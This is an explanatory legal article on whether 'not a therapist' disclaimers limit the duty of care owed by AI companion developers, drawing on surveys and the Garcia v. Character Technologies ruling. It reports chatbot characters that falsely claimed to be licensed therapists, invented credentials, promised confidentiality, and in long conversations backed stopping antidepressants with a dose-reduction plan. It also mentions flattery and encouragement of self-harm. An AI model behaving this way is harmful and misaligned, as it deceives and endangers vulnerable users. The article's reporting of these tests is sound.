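# AI companions that act as therapists: do disclaimers limit the developer's duty of care?

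## What is the legal problem with an AI companion that says it is not a therapist?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship, whether or not the company built it for that purpose. People talk to these chatbots about work, hobbies and family, and some also talk about their grief, panic or depression. The chatbot's replies can amount to *therapy in function*, meaning sustained, personalised help with mental distress, however the product is labelled. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe chatbots as de facto mental health tools for millions of people. According to UMass Chan Medical School, 13% to 20% of teenagers sought emotional support from AI during one two-month period of 2025.

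The companies that make these products generally state that the product is not a therapist. In the United States, where most of the lawsuits and statutes are, it is unsettled how much legal protection that statement gives them. A human therapist who mishandles a patient's crisis can face a malpractice claim and lose their licence. A chatbot company has no licence to lose, and if an injured user sues, it can cite its disclaimer. The user can respond that weeks of conversation with the chatbot looked much like treatment. Much of the dispute is about whether a company can reduce its *duty of care*, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm another person, by the way it describes its product.

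### How an assistant becomes a companion

Replika, which launched in 2017, is the best-known app built for companionship from the start. Users pick a name and an avatar, choose whether to have a friend or a romantic partner, and can hold voice calls with it. According to *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Replika's website opens with "The AI companion who cares. Always here to listen and talk."

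OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some people use it as they would Replika. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 users of each product and interviewed 30 people. Some treated ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some treated Replika as a writing assistant. Everyone surveyed had used the chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, so the study describes heavy users and cannot show how common the behaviour is. In a complaint filed against OpenAI in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that year, allege that he began by using ChatGPT for homework and came to consult it as a confidant (summarised in Stanford Medicine, 2025).

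Memory contributes much to this shift. When a chatbot retains what a user disclosed last week, the user can return to the subject without explaining it again, and the exchange starts to resemble a relationship with a history. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who use companion chatbots, finds that memory makes the companion recognisable from one session to the next, so an interruption or a lapse of memory can hurt. Persona adds to the effect. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that many users give a character that suits them to general-purpose chatbots whose makers did not design them for companionship. Availability also contributes. The users whom Manoli and colleagues studied valued a partner that was there at any hour and never lost patience, which no human friend or counsellor can match.

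Warm, personal replies are harder to attribute to anyone's decision. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) points out that a chatbot seems human mainly because of its language, and that this quality often arises without deliberate design and may not be fully under the developer's control. Still, developers clearly have some control. When users protested OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model in August 2025, the company temporarily restored it and, as Manoli and colleagues recount, worked to make the successor "warmer and friendlier". This control matters legally because courts more readily hold a company responsible for a use it encouraged or could foresee than for one nobody could have expected.

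California and New York distinguish AI companions from assistants differently, the first by capability and the second by design. California's Senate Bill 243, available in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers a system with human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", but exempts a bot that people use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a sustained relationship by doing all three of the following: retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. New York also exempts any system whose maker primarily designed and marketed it for efficiency, research or technical help.

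A general assistant that many people confide in could therefore count as a companion in California but not in New York. The law firm Baker McKenzie also reads New York's definition as the narrower one, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cautions that companies with general-purpose products may remain unsure whether the laws cover them.

### Three things that "disclaimer" can mean

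Lawyers and companies use the word "disclaimer" for three different kinds of statement, and a different legal rule governs each.

A *status notice* describes what the product is or is not. Replika's help site states that its chatbot is not "a sentient being, a human, or a licensed mental health professional". Character.AI states that the characters its users chat with are fictional and not licensed professionals, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is Character AI?*

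A notice that an AI companion is not a therapist can seem inconsistent with its marketing. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that the company behind Ash, a mental health app, promotes it as "the first AI designed for therapy". But in a notice that appears in a document on the website of the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, the company says it did not design Ash to treat or diagnose disorders. It adds that using the app creates no "medical professional-patient relationship". With that last statement, the company goes beyond describing its product and tries to settle a question that a court would normally decide from the facts.

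Status notices, such as a statement that the companion is not a therapist, are relevant to licensing law, which restricts *holding out*, or presenting oneself by title, words or conduct as qualified or licensed in a profession. They are also relevant to whether there is a *special relationship*, such as that between therapist and patient, which obliges one party to protect the other or a third person.

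A *warning* tells the user about a danger of using the product. OpenAI warns on its help page *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* that ChatGPT may produce output unsuitable for some audiences or ages, and advises care in exposing children to it. California now requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

Warnings matter mainly in product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. Under this law, a company may have to pay because it failed to tell users about a risk it knew of or should have known of. Telling users that a companion is not a therapist does not necessarily warn them of such a risk. Someone who reads "not a therapist" does not learn, for instance, that the safeguards in OpenAI's model can become less reliable as a conversation grows long, a weakness OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post quoted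 by Public Citizen. Instructions do not always name a risk either. Replika sensibly asks users in a crisis to leave the app and call emergency services, but a user could follow that advice without learning what might go wrong if they stayed.

A *waiver* is a contract term in which the user gives up a claim against the company or agrees to cap it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A person on a free account could recover at most $100, and a subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year at most $240. Under the same terms, OpenAI provides the service "as is", most disputes go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and the user gives up the right to a jury. The cap applies only as far as the law permits,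 and users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms.

One mother testified that Character.AI had invoked a clause of this kind (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). She said the company relied on a contract her son supposedly signed at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Contract law determines whether such a term binds the user, and a waiver can fail even if the user clicked "accept".

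One document can contain a status notice, a warning and a waiver. *Privacy & Terms*, the user agreement for the emotional wellbeing app Wysa, includes a status notice in which the user acknowledges dealing with software and not a person. It also warns that the app is unsuitable for people with severe and enduring mental health problems and is not recommended in a crisis. Its waiver caps the company's liability at a year's fees, but the cap excludes any liability that the law forbids Wysa to limit, and the agreement gives death or personal injury caused by Wysa's own negligence as an example. The waiver may therefore give Wysa no protection for the most serious harms, though the notice and the warning could still count in its favour.

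### What an injured user has to prove

Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases usually combine several claims. Baker McKenzie lists negligence and two product liability theories, failure to warn and *design defect*. A design defect is a danger built into a product that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Some plaintiffs also claim wrongful death or infliction of emotional distress.

Negligence has four elements, and a plaintiff has to establish every one of them:

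- **Duty.** The company owed this user an obligation to take care. American courts generally treat this as a question of law, so a judge decides it and not a jury.
- **Breach.** The company fell short of the care it owed, for example by releasing a product without safeguards that a reasonable company would have included.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between the two is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. Where someone was already ill before opening the app, this may be the hardest element to prove.
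- **Damage.** The user suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates. Physical injury and death qualify. Courts are more reluctant to compensate emotional distress that stands alone.

A duty of care is different from the *standard of care*, which is how much care the duty demands. A passer-by who bandages a stranger's arm and a surgeon who operates on it both have to take care, but a court compares the passer-by with a sensible ordinary person and the surgeon with a competent surgeon. For an AI companion, the first question is whether the company owes its users any care. If it does, the second question is whether a court should compare it with a reasonable software company or a competent therapist. On its face, "not a therapist" answers only the second question. A company that is not a therapist could still owe its users the care of a reasonable company.

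The three kinds of disclaimer affect different parts of a negligence claim. A status notice may influence what relationship a court finds between the company and the user, and so the duty or standard of care. A warning may help to show that the company behaved reasonably, or that the user knew of the danger and went ahead, which can reduce the damages in most states. A waiver is a contractual defence. If it is valid, a plaintiff who has proved all four elements of negligence may still recover little or nothing.

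### What an early ruling decides

Most news about these cases concerns rulings that come long before a trial. A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and why the defendant should pay. The defendant often answers with a *motion to dismiss*, a request to end the case at the start. In federal court, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. California's state courts have a similar procedure, called a demurrer. At this stage, nobody testifies and the judge does not weigh competing evidence.

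A plaintiff who survives such a motion has therefore won only the chance to prove the case. The judge has not found that the chatbot caused the harm or that the company was careless. A dismissal may not be final either, since judges often let plaintiffs rewrite the complaint and try again. But if a judge holds that companies owe no duty to users in the plaintiff's position, the negligence claim fails however strong the evidence is.

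If the case goes on, the parties move to discovery, where they question witnesses under oath and exchange documents such as chat logs, internal safety tests and records of who saw which notice. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a jury to resolve. A trial comes only after that, and then perhaps an appeal. An appellate decision usually binds the courts below it, while a trial court's decision does not bind other courts, though their judges may find it persuasive. Many cases settle along the way, with no ruling on who was right. An enforceable arbitration clause can take the whole dispute out of court before any judge considers the duty of care.

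### A sample case

An invented case makes it easier to compare the legal rules. A company advertises an app as "always here to listen". The app holds open-ended conversations, remembers earlier ones and offers guided exercises for low mood. At sign-up, it displays the words "not a therapist", and users click to accept terms of use that cap the company's liability. An adult with depression uses the app every night for six weeks. The user then has a crisis, turns to the app and suffers serious harm.

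On these facts, the company has a waiver and a notice that the app is not a therapist, but no warning. Nothing on the screen mentions a danger to people with depression or the app's limits in an emergency. The advertising and exercises are evidence that the app functions as therapy, and the notice is evidence against it. Causation remains open because the facts do not establish whether different replies, or a prompt referral to a crisis line, would have prevented the harm.

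Two variants each change one fact. In the first, the user is 16, so the contract may not bind them, and rules that protect only minors apply. In the second, the user is an adult, but in the third week the chatbot generates the claim that it is a licensed therapist, which contradicts the sign-up notice.

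## Do people rely on these products as therapy, and do the notices change that?

A court deciding a negligence claim will usually ask whether the harm was *foreseeable*, meaning that a reasonable company would have expected harm of that kind. It may also ask whether the user relied on the chatbot by trusting its replies and acting on them. Surveys are good evidence of foreseeability, because a company can hardly call a use unexpected when millions of people report it. They are weaker evidence of reliance, because someone can ask a chatbot for advice and then ignore it.

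### How many people use chatbots for support

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* breaks down the same survey by age and shows that use falls from 20% among adults under 30 to 2% among those aged 65 or over. Far fewer people use chatbots for companionship, at most 7% in any age group, so much of the emotional support seems to come from products that users do not regard as companions.

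The most detailed figures on young people come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 conducted in November 2025. In the survey, 19.2% said they had ever sought advice from an AI chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, or about 8.2 million people when weighted to the US population. This does not measure how many young people use a chatbot as a therapist, because the question would cover a student who complained once about a bad exam as well as someone with severe depression. The 1 in 12 respondents who sought such advice at least monthly are probably closer to the group using a chatbot as a therapist.

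Use appears to be growing quickly. The figure was 13.1% in an earlier survey by the same team, which used slightly different wording, and RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the change as a rise of more than 40% in a year. The rise may have taken less than a year, because the earlier survey's published methods, in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, date it to February and March 2025, although McBain and colleagues date it to 2024.

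Other surveys of young people produced lower numbers. Pew found that 12% of US teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). In England, 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students said they used chatbots for mental health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). Wording may explain some of the gap, since a teenager who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may not call that mental health support. The English figure still gives reason to doubt claims that most teenagers now use a chatbot as a therapist.

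### Who relies on them most

For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. About 35% said they used AI tools for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week, far above Pew's figure, which covers adults of all ages. Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel and caution against treating the sample as nationally representative.

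The survey's comparisons between respondents are more informative than its headline figure. Ninety-nine people, or 5.5%, counted as heavy users, a group that includes anyone who discussed their mental health with AI every day. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for factors such as age and income. Most respondents clearly preferred human professionals, but heavy users rated the two kinds of help almost equally. Among the 511 people who had used both, 28% said they had seen professionals less often since they started using AI. The survey cannot show that the chatbots caused this, because people also stop therapy when they recover or run out of money.

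*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study that found a similar pattern. Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. The higher share among distressed users matters more for foreseeability than the overall number of users, because a company that plans for an average, healthy user would overlook the people who are more likely to use the product this way.

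Most users have other help. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports a September 2025 poll of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. About three-quarters said they would have someone else to talk to if they lost access to the chatbot, and 17% said they would have nobody. Nearly all the chatbot users in the English survey also got help from friends, family or professionals, although about two-thirds still wanted more support. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot for advice. A company could cite these findings to argue that people generally use its product alongside other care, but that argument would be weak against a claim by someone who had nobody else to talk to.

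### What the companies know about users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The technology newsletter Platformer applied these rates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. The groups overlap, so adding these numbers would count some people more than once.

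OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that a method sensitive enough to find them also produces false alarms, so the company expects its estimates to change. The figures also include users' distress that in many cases had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Even so, OpenAI would struggle to argue that, after October 2025, it could not have foreseen that people in crisis would use its product.

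In the same post, OpenAI says more than 170 clinicians helped it write and assess replies, and it estimates that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. The company could cite this work as evidence of reasonable care. The work could also help an injured user show that a safer design was feasible, though American courts restrict the use of later improvements to prove earlier fault. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which could make it harder to hold a chatbot to a professional standard. OpenAI has also announced a feature that would let an adult user name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify when the user may need support.

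The date of this knowledge matters because a court asks what the company knew or should have known when the harm occurred. Adam Raine, for example, died before the company published these estimates in October 2025. Plaintiffs need earlier evidence for harm before then, and some of it was public. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) collects accounts of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or endorsed delusions, drawn from searches of news media and academic databases that ended in July 2025. Its authors, who strongly favour regulation, acknowledge that the collection is anecdotal, and some of the cases are tests by people posing as patients. The report cannot show how common such replies were, but it shows that the news media had already reported the danger.

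Internal documents could reveal more. In November 2026, The New York Times reported on one that an OpenAI employee had shared with it. Requests for life advice made up about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to the document as described in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), and nearly half of those requests were about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Life advice is a much broader category than mental distress, so the figure does not contradict the small percentages that OpenAI published. But it suggests that the company tracks personal use in some detail, and plaintiffs can request such records in discovery.

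### What happens when a user asks for credentials

Journalists and consumer groups have posed as users to record some of what appears on the screen, which surveys do not capture.

In 2025, a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media spent weeks messaging therapist characters on Meta's AI Studio, a tool for creating chatbots that people can use on Instagram. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* opens with an exchange in which the reporter mentioned being severely depressed and asked whether the character was a licensed therapist. The chatbot replied that it was a licensed psychologist and that the conversation was completely confidential. When the reporter asked for its credentials, it invented a doctorate, a board certification, more than ten years of experience and a licence number, which it offered to help the reporter check. Most of the therapy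 characters produced similar credentials when the reporter pressed for them.

The reporter had created some of the characters and was looking for false claims, so the test does not show how often ordinary users encounter such claims. But the first false claim came in answer to a simple question that a cautious patient ought to ask, so a user who distrusted the character and tried to check would have come away with more reason to trust it.

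Two consumer advocacy groups, U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, later ran a longer test on Character.AI, described in *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026). One researcher chose four of the site's most used therapist characters and its most used general psychiatrist character. Users had created all five, and each had between 1.3 million and 7.3 million recorded interactions. The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressant and psychiatrist, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

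One of the characters falsely claimed to be licensed. The researcher also asked all five whether they would share what the user was telling them, and each promised confidentiality. The psychiatrist character included the exceptions a real clinician would mention, for the patient's consent and for a risk of harm. But Character.AI's terms and privacy policy allow the company to distribute and commercialise what users type.

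The medical advice also changed as the conversations grew longer. Early replies warned against stopping the medication without a doctor's help, but two of the five characters eventually supported it and supplied a plan. One therapist character recommended a doctor's guidance at message 68, then set out a schedule for reducing the dose at message 97. Fewer than 20 messages later, it encouraged the user to set professional advice aside. OpenAI had already acknowledged the same weakness in its own safeguards, so this type of failure was publicly known at the time of the test.

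The test covered only five conversations on one platform, and the researcher steered each one towards stopping medication. Both groups campaign for stricter rules. Their findings show that popular characters could produce these replies, but not how often they do.

### What happened to the notices

Character.AI showed two notices during the test. The first appeared when the user opened a chat with a therapist or psychiatrist character, and disappeared once the user started sending messages. It said the character was not a real person or licensed professional, and that nothing in the chat could replace professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. The second stayed below the text box throughout. It said the character was AI, not a real person, and told the user to treat everything it said "as fiction" and not to rely on it as fact or advice.

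Only the first notice mentions licences, so the text that directly contradicts a character's false claim to be licensed had disappeared before the character could make it. The second is broad enough to cover such a claim, but the user has to work out that "fiction" includes the answer to a serious question about credentials or privacy. Neither notice mentions confidentiality or warns that safety advice may weaken in a long conversation.

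Other parts of the service made the notices less convincing. One character's public profile called it a licensed therapist, and the psychiatrist character's profile offered diagnosis and treatment, although Character.AI's rules forbid users to create characters that give medical advice. Three dots appeared before each reply, as if a person were typing. After the researcher left, the site sent emails saying that "Therapy bot" had sent a message. Hengesbach and Winters leave open whether the notices are sufficient in this setting, and courts ask much the same question when they decide whether a warning is legally adequate.

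### The evidence that chatbots can help

A judge deciding whether to impose a duty may also consider what the public would lose if companies withdrew these products. Human therapists are expensive and often have waiting lists. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 22% turn to chatbots for health information because they are free or cheap, and 18% use them for health matters they are uncomfortable talking about.

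The strongest clinical evidence concerns Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built for mental health treatment. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, summarises a randomised trial that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025. Participants who used Therabot had a significant reduction in depressive symptoms compared with people on a waiting list. They also reported a bond with the chatbot similar to the one patients form with a human therapist. Because the comparison was with a waiting list, the trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Some of the improvement may also have come from the attention participants received or their expectation of getting better.

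These results do not transfer easily to AI companions or general assistants. According to Hengesbach and Winters, the trial chatbot's developers trained it on data based on current best practice in therapy. The editorial describes similar care at Wysa and at Woebot, a therapy chatbot that has since closed. Mental health professionals supervised the design of both, the replies were often scripted, and the software directed users in crisis to emergency help. Both companies also labelled their products as an addition to professional care. The editorial argues that developers of general-purpose chatbots, by contrast, have a commercial reason to keep users engaged and often respond to dangers only after something has gone wrong.

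The boundary is less clear to outsiders than this suggests. Ueda and colleagues list Replika alongside Woebot as a product explicitly marketed for mental health support, despite the status notice on Replika's help site. If researchers group the two products together, some customers probably do too.

Some evidence suggests that general-purpose chatbots help people, but most of it is self-reported. Hengesbach and Winters cite a study whose participants described better relationships and progress in recovering from trauma and loss. McBain and colleagues found in their survey that 92% of the young people who had sought advice considered it at least somewhat helpful. They note that this may partly reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. A user who wanted to stop their medication, for example, might well have rated the agreeable replies in the Character.AI test as helpful.

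Heavy use may itself cause harm. Hengesbach and Winters also cite a study in which people who used chatbots more each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this correlation does not show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

### Whether users understand a notice and rely on the chatbot anyway

The surveys show fairly clearly that people can confide in a chatbot without believing it is human. McBain and colleagues gave respondents examples of AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, before asking whether they had sought advice from one, so the young people who said yes knew, at least when they answered, that they had been talking to software. The heavy users in the survey by Ueda and colleagues also knew they were comparing AI with human professionals, and they rated the two almost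 equally. A notice that the chatbot is "not a real person" gives users like these no new information.

Being aware of risks in general does not seem to keep people away either. Young adults are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49% of adults under 30 told Kikuchi and colleagues that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said they do more to help. The usage figures come from a different Pew survey with different respondents, so the young adults who see harm may not be the ones who use chatbots for support. Some may also believe that chatbots are bad for lonely people in general but safe for themselves.

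A user may know that a chatbot is software and still believe that the conversation is private, that a qualified clinician checks the replies, or that the safety advice will be as good at midnight as it was at lunchtime. The surveys did not cover these beliefs. Such beliefs may go uncorrected for a long time, because 63% of the young people who sought advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it. For these users, the notice on the screen may be the only thing that contradicts the chatbot's replies.

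None of these surveys or tests compared people who saw a notice with similar people who did not, so they cannot show how much a notice changes behaviour. They cannot prove a company's claim that its notice made users more careful, or a plaintiff's claim that notices never work.

More frequent reminders would solve the problem of a disappearing notice, but they could harm some isolated users. Someone with nobody else to talk to might take a reminder during a painful disclosure as a rejection and stop talking without seeking help elsewhere. This is plausible because one study found that interruptions can hurt teenagers who use companion chatbots, though it did not test reminders. The effect may also depend on the reminder's content, since an offer to connect the user with a person could work quite differently from a message that only repeats that the chatbot is not human.

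OpenAI trains its models to encourage contact with other people in their replies when a user seems too attached. Its published example combines warmth with a statement that the chatbot should not replace human relationships. In difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of the updated model's replies met the company's standards, according to its automated grading, up from 50% for the previous version. The grading doesn't measure whether users then contact other people.

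In an individual lawsuit, the user's own records may be more useful than any survey. The adult in the sample case may have understood the sign-up notice and still found the app helpful, or may have forgotten the notice within days. The chat logs could help settle which happened, particularly if the user asked whether the app was a real therapist and acted on the answer.

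## Does the developer owe its users a duty of care at all?

American negligence law gives an injured user two main ways to establish that a chatbot company owed them a duty of care. The user can show that the company's own conduct created a foreseeable risk of harm. Drivers, for example, owe a duty to pedestrians they don't know because driving can injure people nearby. Alternatively, the user can show a special relationship with the company, which can create a duty even if the company did nothing to cause the danger. A working lifeguard has a legal duty to help a drowning swimmer, for instance, although a bystander generally does not.

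A notice that an AI companion is not a therapist is evidence against a special relationship between the company and the user. It is a much weaker defense to a claim based on risk, because that claim does not depend on such a relationship.

### The rule on suicide

Several of the chatbot lawsuits concern suicide. Courts have traditionally held that, as a general rule, nobody has a legal duty to prevent another person's suicide. Judges have reasoned that suicide is a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between the death and anyone else's earlier carelessness. Without a limit like this, a lender could be sued for calling in a debt, or an employer for dismissing a worker, whenever the person affected died by suicide.

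Courts recognise exceptions, which vary by state. A jail or psychiatric hospital must take reasonable care to protect the people it holds. A mental health professional may owe a similar duty to a patient, though in 1988 California's Supreme Court refused to extend it to church pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. Some courts allow a claim if the defendant's wrongdoing caused the person's mental illness or an impulse the person could not resist.

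An AI companion does not fit neatly into any of these exceptions. The company does not confine the user, and it denies giving treatment. But it built and released the product the user was talking to, so it is not a bystander either.

### What Megan Garcia alleged

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied these rules to a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, in an order filed on 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. The defendants had moved to dismiss the case, so Conway took Garcia's factual allegations as true.

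Garcia alleged that her son, Sewell, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over, and became addicted to it within a couple of months. He grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the chatbot and blamed social media. Sewell talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and died in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of them.

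The complaint also described how the founders, before the app existed, had developed a conversational model at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. According to Garcia, Google employees had raised the concern that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's output. This history later helped her case for a duty of care, because it suggested that the defendants knew about the danger before they released anything.

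### How the judge found a duty

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway began with Florida's version of the suicide rule, which she took from *Surloff v. Regions Bank* (2015). Under that rule, a defendant who ordinarily has no duty to prevent self-harm can assume one by taking custody and control of the person.

Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody or control of her son. She relied instead on the company's control of the app, which she alleged it had aimed at minors. Conway replied that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control of a product like control of a person. Conway contrasted the company with a hospital, whose duty rests on the patient's confinement and on its ability to supervise, monitor and restrain the patient. A chatbot company can monitor a conversation and end it, but it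 cannot restrain the user.

Conway nevertheless held, on the other ground, that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty "either to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken". In Florida, anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" has a duty if they can control the risk. Conway described the complaint as "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the dangers. She held that they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control by releasing Character.AI to the public.

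Conway discussed duty in about two pages of a 49-page order and did not explain how the suicide rule and the risk rule fit together. The best explanation is probably that the suicide rule protects people who merely failed to intervene, while the risk rule applies to people who made the danger worse. But the distinction is not always clear. A bank that calls in a debt also acts, and it may well foresee that the debtor will despair. A chatbot company could argue on appeal that little would remain of the suicide rule if foreseeable risk were always enough to create a duty. A plaintiff could answer that a bank, unlike a chatbot, does not talk with the debtor every night about wanting to die.

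In *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, the liability researcher Raqda Sayidali explains that the ruling requires a developer to anticipate kinds of harm rather than the exact events that lead to one teenager's death. These are harms that could reasonably follow from offering minors a human-like, engaging chatbot, such as addictive use or greater vulnerability to self-harm. She also cautions that Florida sets a low threshold for duty and that courts in other states might decide differently on the same facts.

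### Florida's zone-of-risk rule

The rule that Conway applied comes from a case about an underground power line. Thomas McCain was operating a mechanical trencher when its blade hit the line. A Florida Power employee had marked the areas where it was safe to dig, and there was some evidence that McCain was inside one of them. A jury awarded him $175,000, after a 30% reduction for his own carelessness. An appeal court overturned the award because it considered the injury unforeseeable, and McCain took the case to the Florida Supreme Court.

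Justice Kogan, writing for the majority in *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992), restored the jury's verdict and explained that the appeal court had confused the two roles foreseeability plays in a negligence case. A judge decides duty by asking whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk", meaning a general threat of harm to others. A jury decides causation, usually by asking whether the specific injury was a foreseeable result of that conduct or a freak event. Duty is only the "minimal threshold" that lets a plaintiff into court, and a defendant who owed a duty can still win on causation.

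Florida Power had taken extensive precautions, and no similar accident was on record. Kogan accepted that a jury could consider both facts, along with McCain's own fault, in deciding breach or causation, but held that they did not relieve the company of its duty. On the question of duty, the precautions counted against the company because they showed that it understood the risk, or should have.

A chatbot company's disclaimer could likewise count both for and against it. Replika's instruction to leave the app and call emergency services in a crisis may show that the company took some care, but it also makes it hard for the company to deny that it expected people in crisis to use the app. Removing such notices would still be unwise. A company would lose evidence of reasonable care, and its duty might well rest on other proof of what it knew, such as OpenAI's published estimates of how many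 users show signs of suicidal planning.

### What a notice can still do

Florida Power's markings are the closest thing in *McCain* to a disclaimer. Justice Overton wrote a separate opinion to emphasise that proper markings can reduce or eliminate a power company's liability. Someone who digs where they know or should know it is unsafe will normally bear most or all of the responsibility. The company would still owe that person a duty, but the person would struggle to prove that the company's carelessness, rather than their own decision to dig there, caused the injury.

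A clear warning in a companion app, for example that its safety advice can fail in long conversations, could help the company in the same way. The user's share of the blame can decide the case. Under a 2023 Florida statute, a plaintiff who is more than half at fault recovers nothing in most negligence claims.

However, the notice in the sample case is much weaker than Florida Power's markings because it does not identify a danger. In the variant where the chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, the user's position resembles McCain's. McCain had evidence that he was digging where the company had told him it was safe, and the user could argue that the chatbot's claim also signalled safety.

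### The other rulings in *Garcia*

Conway let most of Garcia's remaining claims go ahead. Against the product liability claims, the defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product. American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, but they have disagreed about apps. Conway drew on a Florida trial court's decision in a case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, where the plaintiff alleged that the app's design had distracted a driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas in it.

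Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, treating it as a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia alleged several design defects, for example that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway accepted that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but she reasoned that the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

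Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, rejects this distinction. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is strongest for the human mannerisms, because a character's "Uhm" is part of both the design and what the character expresses. It is weaker for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations, although Goldman also doubts that a court could constitutionally require age checks.

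The classification matters because strict product liability can make a company pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care, so the plaintiff does not have to prove negligence. Critics consider this too harsh for AI. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), warns that strict liability could discourage companies from releasing systems that do more good than harm.

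The failure-to-warn claim also survived. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology or routinely read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority that required such allegations, and found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. Goldman asks whether a warning inside the app would have reached her, since her son was the one using it.

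Conway allowed several other claims to continue:

- **Negligence per se**, which treats the breach of a safety statute as negligence. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Conway found that neither side had properly argued whether the chats amounted to that.
- **Unjust enrichment**, a claim to recover a benefit that the defendant could not fairly keep, here Sewell's subscription fees and personal data.
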